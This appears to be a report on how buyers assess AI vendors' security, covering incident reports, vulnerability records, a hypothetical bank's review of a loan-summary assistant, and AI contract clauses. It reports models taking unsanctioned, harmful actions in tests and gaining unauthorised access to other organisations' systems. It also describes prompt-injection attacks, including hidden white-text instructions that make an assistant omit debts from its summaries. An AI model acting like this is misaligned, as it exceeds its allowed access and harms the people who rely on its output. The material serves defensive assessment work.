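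Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions roughly 80% of the time, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time (eWeek). The lower rate is still high, even for a scenario designed to bring out bad behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they are more aware of being evaluated.

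### How much one incident shows

The number of incidents a developer reports depends partly on how thoroughly it searches. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three cases, found in its own records, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some relevant records. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a fourth case, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

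Such incidents are also common. Meta disclosed one, and METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Ciaran Martin, the founder of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the best-known cases had different causes, but "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored".

An example with invented numbers shows how a buyer might weigh one incident report. Suppose a careful developer has a 20% chance of a serious incident in a year and a careless one has a 60% chance. Suppose also that the careful developer would detect and disclose 90% of its incidents, but the careless one only 20%. The chance that a developer publishes an incident that year is then 18% (0.2 × 0.9) if it is careful and 12% (0.6 × 0.2) if it is careless. A buyer who first thought a developer equally likely to be careful or careless should,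 after it reports an incident, think it 60% likely to be careful.

The answer changes if the victim would have exposed the incident anyway, because the careless developer's willingness to hide things no longer matters. The chances are then 20% for the careful developer and 60% for the careless one, so the incident makes it 75% likely that the developer is careless. Who discovered the problem can therefore matter more than how many problems there were. In the Hugging Face case, the evidence is mixed because the victim announced the attack first but OpenAI identified its own agents as the cause. A second incident with the same cause would count against the developer much more than the first, because the developer would have known what to fix.

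### Failures in operation

The AI development profile covers training and testing models, so PO.5.1 and PO.5.3 apply to all the incidents above. The profile leaves out deployment and operation, where a buyer's data is usually at risk.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email that caused Copilot to leak confidential information, even if the employee didn't click on anything. The security company Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the two companies made it public in June. Microsoft rated it critical and said no customers had been affected.

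The NIST task closest to EchoLeak is PW.5.1, which covers treating a model's inputs and outputs as potentially hostile. A developer could have trained the underlying model carefully and still left this flaw in the product, because the danger came from giving one assistant access to both strangers' emails and private files. The repair took about four months, longer than the 90 days many researchers allow before they publish. Customers didn't have to install anything, but they had no way to know during those months that they were exposed. The fix closed one route for leaks, but it is still unclear whether the underlying weakness can be fixed at all.

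The October 2026 intrusion into Anthropic's business systems was even further from model development. Cathedral, a security start-up, said its AI agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said no model weights, source code or conversations were involved. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) gives both accounts.

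Both sides in the Cathedral case agree that outsiders got in through another company's software. PW.4.4, on checking acquired components, covers software that goes into a product, but not the programs a developer uses to run its offices. A SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 audit is more likely to cover those programs, depending on its scope. A customer could ask Anthropic which outside programs can reach customer records and what access it has removed since October.

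### Reading a vulnerability record

Serious incidents are too rare for a buyer to learn much about a small vendor from them, but most software companies fix flaws every month. Many of these flaws get a number in the CVE list, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, as EchoLeak did (CVE-2025-32711). A vendor may have no entries because it has no flaws, because nobody has looked, or because it repairs its hosted service without telling anyone. The last two are common enough that an empty record should not reassure a buyer. A vendor with 40 entries is probably looking hard for flaws if its own staff found most of them and fixed them within weeks. It would be a bad sign if outsiders had found all 40 and several had the same cause.

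Repair time should run from the day the vendor received the report. Averages can mislead because they usually leave out flaws that are still open. Suppose a vendor receives 100 reports, fixes the 60 easy ones in ten days on average and leaves the other 40 open for six months. It can truthfully advertise an average repair time of ten days. A buyer should ask what share of all reports the vendor fixed within 30 and 90 days, and how long its oldest unfixed serious flaw has been open.

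In RV.1.3, NIST recommends a vulnerability disclosure policy that covers AI models. A good policy gives an address for reports, a target response time and a promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. Researchers have less reason to examine anything a bug bounty excludes, so its scope is worth checking. In September 2025, Microsoft fixed a flaw, reported by the researcher Adam Logue, that could leak data through Copilot. Microsoft paid him nothing because it had decided Microsoft 365 Copilot was outside its bounty programme. Companies can have good reasons for exclusions, such as protecting a supplier's systems from outside testers, but then somebody else has to test the excluded parts.

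Vendors also disagree about whether prompt injection is a vulnerability. One argument against counting it is that every language model is susceptible to some degree, so a list of successful prompts would never end. But a data leak does a company the same harm whether a prompt or a conventional software flaw caused it. The SSDF's definition of a vulnerability is broad enough to include prompt injection, since it covers misplaced trust in another component. Many companies count an injection only if it has a clear security effect, such as revealing data the attacker had no right to see.

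That compromise can exclude flaws that matter to the insurer. If a hidden sentence makes its contract tool omit an unfavourable clause from a summary, the vendor might close the report as "unexpected model behaviour" because no data leaked and nobody gained access to anything. Yet the insurer bought the tool to find such clauses, so this could be the most expensive flaw. The insurer should ask how the vendor would classify that example before relying on a statement that the product has "no known vulnerabilities".

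### When finding flaws is easier than fixing them

AI has made flaws much easier to find. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October alone than in any earlier full year. A buyer that treated a long list of patches as a warning would now have to avoid most large suppliers.

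Repairs have not always kept up with the discovery of flaws. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%. The maintainers have to make the fixes, and some of the reports may have been recent, so this rate is not a fair measure of Anthropic's own repair record. But many of these projects may be components of products that companies buy, and attackers can use AI to search the same code.

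A vendor's capacity to fix flaws is therefore a better guide to its future security than the number it has found. If the insurer's vendor receives 30 valid reports a month and can fix 20, it will have 120 unfixed flaws after a year. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, by VulnCheck's count, so the vendor doesn't have to fix every flaw at once, but it does need a sensible way to decide which to fix first and enough engineers to stop the backlog from growing. The insurer can check both by asking for the number of open flaws at the end of each of the last six months, broken down by severity.

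## How enterprise buyers review an AI vendor

Buyers can't review every record a vendor could produce, so much of a review consists of choosing what to ask for. Research on how they choose is limited, consisting mainly of one large survey of security leaders and a few small interview studies, the most detailed of them on American public bodies. No comparable study seems to follow banks or insurers through an AI purchase.

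### How many buyers check

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of respondents said their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before using them. That total includes 40% who reviewed their tools periodically and 24% who did so only once. The World Economic Forum surveyed 804 qualified respondents, including 316 chief information security officers and 105 chief executives, in 92 countries between August and October 2025.

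A year earlier, the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), which had only 321 qualified respondents, had put the share at 37%. The 27-percentage-point rise is far too large to be sampling error, but the two surveys may have reached different kinds of organisation, and neither seems to have used a random sample. Respondents were also describing their own employers, and "a process" could mean a month of testing or a ten-minute form. More buyers are probably checking AI tools than before, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

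Supplier checks in general tend to stop at the first company in the chain. In the 2026 survey, 66% of organisations evaluated their suppliers' security and 65% involved security staff in purchasing, but only 33% comprehensively mapped their supply chains. The World Economic Forum concludes that many organisations treat supplier security as a compliance checklist. This gap is serious for AI products because the model often comes from a company the buyer has never dealt with.

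### What happens during a purchase

In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities. They found participants through personal introductions, and most of the cities were large, so small towns may do less than the study suggests. Three of the seven cities had already changed their purchasing practices for AI.

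Cities acquired many AI tools without reviewing them. City rules typically let employees buy cheap products without formal procurement, and AI tools are often cheap or free (one city's generative AI pilot cost $5). A city could also adopt another government's contract, usually without renegotiating the terms. Cities got some AI without buying anything, as new features in software they already used, and several employees struggled to switch these features off.

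When employees did ask questions, vendors often refused to answer. One vendor told an IT director that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. Her city had made AI reviews compulsory and considered that answer unacceptable, so she turned the product down. In some other cities, reviewers had no authority to turn a product down, and the purchase went ahead. Even a cooperative vendor's answers could be hard to use. A privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked vendors for statistical measures of accuracy but didn't know what value would be good enough.

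Vendors' written answers are often poor. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed copies of the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions that American state and local governments send to vendors. It also drew on interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Of the 39 forms, 21 contained no performance results, although 18 of those 21 mentioned a way of measuring performance. Twenty-two vendors disclosed little or nothing relevant about training data. Vendors were much better at describing what their products were for.

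A private buyer might get fuller answers, because the vendors worried that competitors would read forms sent to governments. But some vendors could not have answered even in private, because they had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data it was trained on. Public bodies often used SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates as a rough guide instead. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest using the form to start a conversation, then relying on audits, pilots and tests for the assessment.

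Private companies have described a similar problem. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), which draws on interviews with 15 people in industry, reports that firms could not assure their clients that their AI systems were secure because they had no such assurance from their own vendors.

### Why buyers ask

Banks have a stronger reason than most buyers to review AI vendors, because their regulators expect it. In June 2023 the three main US federal bank regulators issued joint guidance on third parties. They told banks that using a supplier does not reduce a bank's own responsibility, and that suppliers supporting critical activities need the closest attention. They also said that if a supplier will not provide what a bank wants, the bank should document what is missing, assess the resulting risk and consider alternatives, such as extra controls or another supplier. Such guidance is not law,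 but the same agencies examine the banks.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is binding and has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Firms must assess technology suppliers before signing, keep a register of their technology contracts, and have exit plans for services that support critical or important functions. They must also consider the risks from subcontractors. DORA is not specific to AI, but it covers arrangements in which a bank's vendor depends on another company's model.

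Large customers also put pressure on vendors. In April 2025, the chief information security officer of JPMorganChase, the largest US bank, published *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025). He wrote that incidents at suppliers over the previous three years had forced the bank to isolate some of them. He asked for "continuous, demonstrable evidence" that security controls work, and objected to relying on annual compliance checks. The letter is mostly about online software in general, but one of its examples is an AI calendar service with access to company email. An attacker who compromised the service could use it to reach confidential messages.

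Opet also complained about hidden "fourth parties", meaning the suppliers of a bank's suppliers, such as the developer of a vendor's model. Few customers can publish a letter like his and expect the industry to respond, but smaller customers may benefit from his. JPMorganChase publishes its demands in its *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025), so a vendor that sells to it has probably already gathered evidence that another bank could ask to see.

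### Ranking a use by risk

In a hypothetical review, a regional bank wants an assistant that reads and summarises loan applicants' accounts, contracts and letters for its loan officers. The vendor, which has 20 employees, has fine-tuned a large AI company's model and runs it through that company's online service, so neither the vendor nor the bank has the model's weights.

The bank receives two other requests for AI tools in the same month, one for a tool that drafts job advertisements and one for a tool that answers employees' questions about internal policies. It decides how thoroughly to review each request by asking what confidential information the tool can reach, whether outsiders can write anything the tool reads, what it can do without a person's approval, and how much harm a wrong answer could cause.

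The job-advertisement tool is the most expensive of the three, but a one-page check is enough because it handles only public text. The policy assistant gets a moderate review because it reads internal documents that only employees can edit. The loan assistant has the highest priority because it reads confidential files, many of them written by applicants who may want to hide a debt, and the standard version can send email.

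Before asking the vendor for anything, the bank decides to buy the assistant without the email feature. Loan officers can send their own messages, and an assistant that cannot contact outsiders has far fewer ways to leak a file. Leaving the feature out costs the bank nothing and reduces the risk more than asking the vendor another 50 questions would. The bank still ranks the use as high-risk because a misleading summary could contribute to a bad loan.

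### Choosing eight tasks

The bank selects eight of the 48 tasks in the AI development profile. It leaves out training on adversarial samples (PW.3.3), for example, because it can test directly whether the assistant resists hostile documents and is not much concerned with how the vendor achieved this. It also leaves out monitoring of development environments (PO.5.3) because the developer's audit report covers most of what it wants to know. Other banks could reasonably choose differently.

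Someone must be responsible for each task. The bank has no contract with the developer, so the vendor has to pass on the bank's questions. This fits task PO.1.3, under which a company gives its security requirements to the suppliers of its components. Booth and colleagues recommend that these requirements cover the security of model development. Before the vendor replies, the bank also decides what evidence would be sufficient, because it is easy to lower a standard after a vendor one likes gives a weak answer.

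| Task | Who is responsible | Evidence the bank wants | What arrives | The bank's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS.1.3, protecting weights | Developer | A SOC 2 Type II report covering who can change the weights | The report, under a confidentiality agreement, with no exceptions for this control | Sufficient |
| PS.2.1, verifying releases | Developer and vendor | A fixed model version and a log of the version behind each answer | The log, but the vendor always uses the newest version | Vendor must fix the version |
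| PW.3.2, data provenance | Developer for original training; vendor for fine-tuning | Main sources for the first; a complete list for the second | Broad categories from the system card; a list of all 6,000 fine-tuning examples and their writers | Bank accepts the gap in the first |
| PW.4.4, checking the acquired model | Vendor | Records of tests on the model before adoption | A test log for the previous version | Vendor must repeat the tests |
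| PW.5.1, handling inputs and outputs | Vendor | A description of the filters and of who can read the logs | A filter for chat messages only; logs open to four engineers | Not sufficient |
| PW.8.2, testing and retesting | Vendor and bank | The vendor's results and the bank's own test | A clean ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a summary with no failures, and a poor result in the bank's test | Conflicting |
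| RV.1.3, disclosing vulnerabilities | Developer and vendor | Policies that cover prompt injection | Both policies, but the vendor's excludes misleading summaries | Vendor must remove the exclusion |
| RV.2.2, responding to vulnerabilities | Vendor and bank | The vendor's rules for withdrawing a model; the bank's plan for working without it | The vendor's rules, but no plan from the lending department | Bank must write a plan |

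For PS.2.1, the bank asks for a fixed version and a log because it never receives a file whose hash or signature it could check.

For PW.3.2, the bank records the gap in the developer's account as a known risk, much as the US regulators advised, because a rival product built on another large model would probably be no better. The bank also asks whether the vendor plans to train on loan files. Booth and colleagues recommend tracking which models have been trained on sensitive data and deciding whether to restrict those models to people who already have access to that data. The vendor says it does not plan to train on the files.

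The missing plan in the last row is the bank's own fault. Nobody in the lending department had considered what would happen if the assistant became unavailable for a week. The bank would have missed this if its review had consisted only of questions to the vendor.

### When a certificate and a test disagree

The vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is genuine, and the auditor found no problems, but the assistant did badly in the bank's own test. Two of the bank's security staff took 100 old loan files, each containing a debt that any summary should mention. They copied each file and added a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, to leave the debt out. Then they ran both sets through the assistant with the settings the loan officers would have.

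The assistant omitted the debt from 3 of the 100 original files and 21 of the 100 altered ones. Before the test, the bank had decided to accept at most two more omissions in the altered files than in the originals, but the difference was 18. Writing the limit down first also helps with the privacy specialist's problem, because the bank bases the limit on how much harm it could tolerate and doesn't need to know what score is normal in the industry.

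The testers also tried to make the assistant include details from another applicant's file. All 100 attempts failed, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The bank first checks its own test, since it has less experience than a professional red team. Someone reads all 24 summaries that omitted the debt and confirms that the grading was right. Without the originals for comparison, the bank would have blamed the hidden instructions for all 21 omissions, when about three would probably have happened anyway.

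Next the bank sends the vendor five of the altered files. The vendor reproduces the result and finds the cause within a day. Its software extracts all the text in a document, including text that human readers can't see, and its filter checks only what users type into the chat window.

The vendor then shows the bank the procedure behind the certificate. The procedure is to test every release with 50 hostile prompts, and the auditor confirmed that the vendor does this. But all 50 are chat messages, and none is hidden in a document. The certificate and the bank's test do not contradict each other, because the auditor checked whether the vendor follows its testing procedure, while the bank measured how the product handles hostile loan files.

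The bank's test is much better evidence than the certificate on whether a hidden instruction can corrupt a summary. The certificate should count for almost nothing on that question, and it would be a mistake to average the two and call the evidence "mixed". The certificate does suggest that the vendor reliably carries out the tests in its procedure, so the bank asks the vendor to add hostile documents to those tests.

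Likewise, if the assistant had resisted every hidden instruction but an auditor had found that former employees could still log in, the good test result would not have made the access problem any less serious.

The vendor changes its software to discard invisible text and to filter documents as well as chat messages. The bank repeats its test with new instructions that the vendor has not seen, some of them in ordinary visible text. The assistant omits the debt from 5 of the altered files and, again, from 3 of the originals, and this result is just within the limit. A difference of two could easily be chance, but 100 files are too few to show that the attack no longer works. The three omissions from unaltered files also matter, because loan officers can't rely on a summary that may leave out a debt even when nobody is attacking.

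### The decision

The bank approves the assistant for 25 loan officers for six months, on these conditions:

- The email feature stays off.
- Loan officers check an applicant's debts in the original documents before recommending a loan.
- The vendor fixes the model version, completes the missing tests on it, and gives 30 days' notice before changing it.
- The bank repeats its 200-file test on each new version, and keeps the old one if the new one exceeds the limit.
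- The vendor accepts reports of misleading summaries as security flaws when a planted instruction caused them.
- The lending department writes a plan for working without the assistant and tries it for a day before the launch.

The head of lending signs the approval, which states that nobody at the bank knows exactly what data the developer used. Lending should sign because it will benefit from the assistant and bear any loss. If the security team signed, lending would have less reason to care about the conditions. The approval expires after six months, so somebody has to make a new decision instead of letting a trial become permanent.

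The condition about checking debts reduces the time the assistant saves. If officers have to reread every file, the bank may decide the product isn't worth buying, however secure it is.

### Buyers without leverage or expertise

The invented bank has security staff who can design a test, and a vendor small enough to care about losing the sale. Many buyers have neither. In the World Economic Forum's survey, 46% of small organisations said they lacked cybersecurity skills, compared with 29% of large ones. The review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites findings that 65% of hospitals used predictive models and 44% assessed bias, with higher rates mainly at larger and more profitable hospitals. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* notes that US health systems without an academic centre typically lack the resources to evaluate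 how ambient AI tools will perform in their own setting.

Buyers usually reduce the work of reviewing vendors by sharing it. The US bank regulators' 2023 guidance allowed banks to collaborate on due diligence, and *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes proposals for networks of health providers that would divide up evaluations and share the findings. The GovAI Coalition, which has more than 600 public bodies as members, created the AI FactSheet and keeps a registry of completed forms.

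Shared assessments work best for facts that are the same for every customer, such as who can change the model's weights, and less well for results that depend on how each customer uses the product. A good test result from another bank would give a buyer little reassurance if that bank's assistant read only documents written by its own employees. Sharing can also spread a weak assessment to hundreds of buyers. According to Kuehnert and colleagues, the coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete and leaves each government to judge the answers.

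Joint buying also takes effort. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* examined how groups of NHS hospitals in England bought AI together. Finding members for the selection panels and organising the process took considerable work with local organisations.

A small buyer can also switch off risky features, keep its most sensitive files away from the product, and test a trial version, all without leverage over the vendor. Running 20 altered documents through an assistant takes an afternoon and requires no knowledge of model training. This test would not detect a rare failure, but if the true failure rate were 21%, the chance of seeing no failures would be only about 1%. If the results are bad and the vendor will not help, the buyer can still reject the product if the reviewer has the authority to stop the purchase.

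### The burden on small vendors

Paperwork is hardest on small vendors because much of it takes the same time whatever the company's size. Suppose the bank's review takes the vendor six working days, and 40 customers a year ask for something similar. That comes to 240 working days, slightly more than one full-time employee works in a year. This is about 5% of the workforce at a vendor with 20 employees, but 0.05% at one with 2,000. Buyers who demand too much may drive out small firms and end up depending on a few large ones, which creates a different risk.

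Adjusting the review to the risk of the use makes more sense than easing it for small vendors. The loan files are just as confidential on a small company's servers, and the World Economic Forum notes that smaller suppliers may lack the resources for strong security. The bank's one-page check for the job-advertisement tool would be right for a vendor of any size, and even for the loan assistant, the bank asked about eight tasks rather than 48.

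Reusing evidence would also help. A vendor can prepare one set of test results and audit reports for all its customers, and buyers can accept it as is. JPMorganChase argues for going further, with standard machine-readable evidence that includes "ingredient lists" for AI components. This would save a lot of time once everyone used the same format, but small vendors would have to pay for the software to produce the evidence and would still face questions about anything the format left out.

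### Keeping up with new versions

Opponents of detailed reviews can also point out that AI products change faster than buyers can review them. Suppose the bank's review took its staff 15 working days, including four for the test. If the developer released a new model every ten weeks, the gap between Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 5.2, repeating the full review for each one would take about 75 working days a year. Few departments would agree to that for one product. JPMorganChase makes the same complaint about "point-in-time" reviews and wants much more real-time monitoring.

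However, most of the evidence stays valid when the model changes. The developer's rules on access to weights and the vendor's disclosure policy are unlikely to change every ten weeks, so the bank can check them once a year. Only the test results and the details of the model need replacing each time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends refreshing the file on an AI provider whenever the model version changes. If the bank spends 11 days a year on the stable parts and four days on each of five new versions, the total falls to 31 days. It should fall further once a program can run the 200 files and staff read only the doubtful summaries.

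Keeping the version fixed gives the bank time to do this, but if a new version repairs a serious flaw, 30 days of testing leaves the bank exposed for 30 more days. The bank therefore needs an exception for urgent fixes, under which it either installs the new version at once and tests it afterwards, or stops using the assistant until testing is finished. Developers also retire old models eventually, so the bank can't postpone a change indefinitely.

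Unannounced changes are the hardest to review. A vendor may add an AI feature to software the bank bought years ago, and the review at purchase could not have covered it. The World Economic Forum notes that organisations with few resources find such additions especially hard to control. The bank can ask its existing suppliers to announce new AI features and leave them off by default, and its administrators can check the settings after each major update. If a feature turns out to read customers' files, the bank should rank its risk as it would for a new purchase, even though no purchase has prompted a review.

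## How the criteria are written into contracts

The conditions a buyer sets in its review bind the vendor only if they are in the contract. In the AI development profile, Booth and colleagues suggest that the companies agree on who performs each task and how each company attests to its share, but they do not provide contract wording.

The insurer buying the contract-review tool could attach a schedule with a row for each task it cares about. The row for protecting weights (PS.1.3) might name the developer as responsible and the developer's yearly SOC 2 report as the attestation. Since the developer has not signed this contract, the row should also require the vendor to obtain the report and hand it over by a fixed date. The insurer then has a claim against the vendor if the report never arrives. Rows that name two companies for the same work are best split, because each company may assume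 the other is doing it.

### Turning a task into a clause

A vendor may offer simpler wording, such as "the vendor shall follow applicable NIST guidance". To win damages for breach, the insurer would have to show what the vendor promised, that the vendor broke that promise, and that a loss followed. Each would be hard to show. Several NIST documents might be "applicable", and the SSDF and its AI profile both let a company leave items out. The wording doesn't require the vendor to keep records, so the insurer may have no proof of what the vendor did. If the tool leaks a file, the vendor can also argue that the leak would have happened anyway. Courts sometimes read an ambiguous term against whoever drafted it, which could be the insurer.

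NIST's advice to retest a model after retraining it or adding data sources (PW.8.2.R2) is specific enough to build a clause on. The insurer's version might read:

The contract requires the vendor to run the tests in Annex B on every new version of the tool, meaning any version in which the vendor or the developer has changed the model, its standing instructions, its filters, or the data and tools it can reach. Ten working days before release, the vendor must send the insurer a test log with the model version, the attempts and successes in each scenario, and every failure. A version passes if the tool sends no file outside the company in 300 attempts, and if hidden instructions make it overlook the marked term in at most two more contracts out of 100. Until a version passes, the insurer may stay on the previous one. If the vendor releases the new version anyway, the insurer may stop using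 the tool and owes no fees until the vendor puts this right. After 30 days, the insurer may end the contract and recover any fees paid in advance.

The trigger in the first paragraph is broader than NIST's because connecting the tool to email can do more harm than retraining it. But vendors may adjust a model's instructions every week, and few would agree to run 500 tests each time. A reasonable compromise is to require a short set of tests for wording changes and the full set for larger ones. The deadline also needs an exception for urgent security fixes, which the vendor could release immediately and test within five working days.

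The contract requires a log because a letter stating that "testing was successful" would not let the insurer check the third paragraph, which sets the pass mark that NIST leaves out. Meeting it does not guarantee safety, since 300 failed attacks are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1%.

To use the remedy in the fourth paragraph, the insurer only has to show that the log is missing or the tool failed. It doesn't have to prove a loss, so it can act before anyone steals a file. It could also ask for a fixed payment for each missed test, though an American court may refuse to enforce a sum far out of proportion to the likely harm.

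### The drafts of the GSA clause

The best-documented large-scale attempt to write AI terms into contracts is clause 552.239-7001 of the General Services Administration (GSA). GSA published two drafts before the final text, and suppliers publicly criticised both.

The clause grew out of several White House policies. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), OMB told agencies to buy AI that is fit for purpose and gives consistent results. President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" then limited agencies to models that follow "unbiased AI principles". In December, OMB issued memorandum M-26-04, setting documentation and disclosure duties for AI contractors and telling agencies to revise their purchasing policies.

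The General Services Administration (GSA) issued the first draft of a contract clause on government use of AI on March 6, 2026, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). GSA allowed two weeks for comments and planned to add the clause to all its Multiple Award Schedule contracts, the long-term agreements through which agencies buy commercial products. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), covered any contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". It would have required contractors to use only American AI systems and given the government a licence to use a contractor's system for "any lawful Government purpose". Contractors would also have had to supply system documentation consistent with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework on request, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

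This was a big change for suppliers. Under a Schedule contract, the government usually gets only the rights in the supplier's standard commercial licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. After the objections, GSA extended the comment period to April 3 and rewrote the clause.

GSA published the revised draft on June 17 and invited comments until August 3. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares the two versions. The June draft applied only when a large language model would process government data. It replaced the ban on foreign AI with a duty to "maximize" the use of models from American companies free of foreign control, and limited the licence to work under the contract. It also stated that contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets.

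After receiving more than 75 comments, GSA issued the final text in memorandum RGO-2026-01 at the end of September. The clause is a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's own regulations for a whole category of contracts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers could use it immediately, ahead of its October 19 effective date, and may add it to existing contracts. The clause remains in force until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal regulation, which would require another round of public comment.

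### What the final clause requires

GSA's final clause applies when the government buys a language model, chatbot, agent or similar product that handles government data. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause is automatically removed from the contract if a contractor uses language models only in its own internal systems. The June draft exempted models inside common commercial products such as word processors, but the final text expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools.

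When the clause applies, it overrides conflicting terms of service, including those that users accept by clicking a button. Private buyers should want the same, because an employee opening the product for the first time could otherwise accept terms that differ from those in the signed contract.

The contractor has to pass the clause down to subcontractors that handle government data and design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model. It must use "best efforts" to vet them and be able to show this with their attestations and records of its own checks. NIST suggests a similar arrangement, but GSA assigns duties under its own clause instead of NIST tasks. American courts disagree on whether "best efforts" requires any more than "reasonable efforts", so a private contract should list the checks.

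The contractor must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours about a material violation of the clause. A private buyer should choose a different trigger, because a hacker may steal data from a vendor that has not violated the clause. A trigger such as "any unauthorised access to our data" would cover both cases.

The contractor must separately report, within seven calendar days, any material change that increases bias, weakens guardrails, or makes the model's answers worse or less truthful. According to Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects it found. The seven days run from the day the contractor identifies the problem. If a vendor changes a filter on March 1 and notices on April 20 that the tool has become easier to mislead, its notice is due on April 27,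 57 days after the change. Because a vendor that never tests its product may never have anything to report, the notice duty works much better alongside a duty to test, like the one in the insurer's clause.

Without waiting for these notices, the government may run its own automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses, and it may suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor dealt with the performance problem. Zava adds that the government may test the system in the form its own users have, and that the contractor must make best efforts to provide the means. This matters because a test of the model alone would miss the filters and document connections in the product.

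If the government ends a contract for cause, the contractor may have to pay the costs of decommissioning the model, up to 25% of the affected order. This cap gives suppliers a figure they can insure against. On a $2 million order, the contractor would pay at most $500,000, so if decommissioning cost $700,000, the agency would pay at least $200,000.

#### Access to the next model

The March draft required contractors to let the government use the old model alongside its replacement for 30 days after a major update and 15 days after a minor one. The final clause keeps those periods but requires only "reasonable efforts" to meet them. If another company controls the model, the contractor must pass on a retirement notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available.

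The periods can be tight even when everyone cooperates. In Zava's example, Anthropic told developers on September 30, 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. A vendor that took all five business days to notify its customers would have told them on October 7, leaving them 54 days. After a 30-day evaluation, they would have had 24 days to switch, or to find another product if the successor failed. Zava also recommends checking the retirement date of the testing software, since OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation service to shut down on November 30 too.

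### How much of it is about secure development

The final clause is mainly meant to safeguard data, as its title suggests. The table lists its main terms beside the closest NIST tasks.

| Term in the GSA clause | Main concern | Nearest NIST task |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of government data and anything built from it | Data | No close match |
| Limits on foreign ownership and control | Origin | PW.4.4, in part |
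| Reasonable efforts to give factual, objective answers | Neutrality and accuracy | No close match |
| Notice of harmful model changes | Behaviour after purchase | PW.8.2, RV.1.2 |
| Government-run assessments | Behaviour after purchase | PW.8.2 |
| Access to successor models | Continuity | PS.4 in the SSDF 1.2 draft |
| Records of what agents did | Oversight | RV.1.1 |

The terms on notices and assessments would help an agency catch a model that has become less secure, but none of the seven terms requires a developer to look for poisoned training data, limit who can alter the weights or keep records of a training run. A vendor could therefore meet all seven with a model whose developer had done little of the work in the AI development profile. An agency that wants assurance about that work has to add its own terms, which it is free to do now that OMB has ended the common attestation requirement.

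### The objections and GSA's response

The sharpest dispute was over open models. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, point out that the June draft covered companies throughout the supply chain, including some with no part in the main contract. A developer that publishes its model's weights may not know that a government contractor is using them.

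*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes complaints from both model publishers and the platforms that offer their models. Nvidia, which publishes open models, objected to placing duties on publishers that never receive government data. It argued that these publishers could not meet the requirements, so the rule would shut their models out of federal work. Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for models it does not control. Microsoft was also concerned about its role in offering third-party open models.

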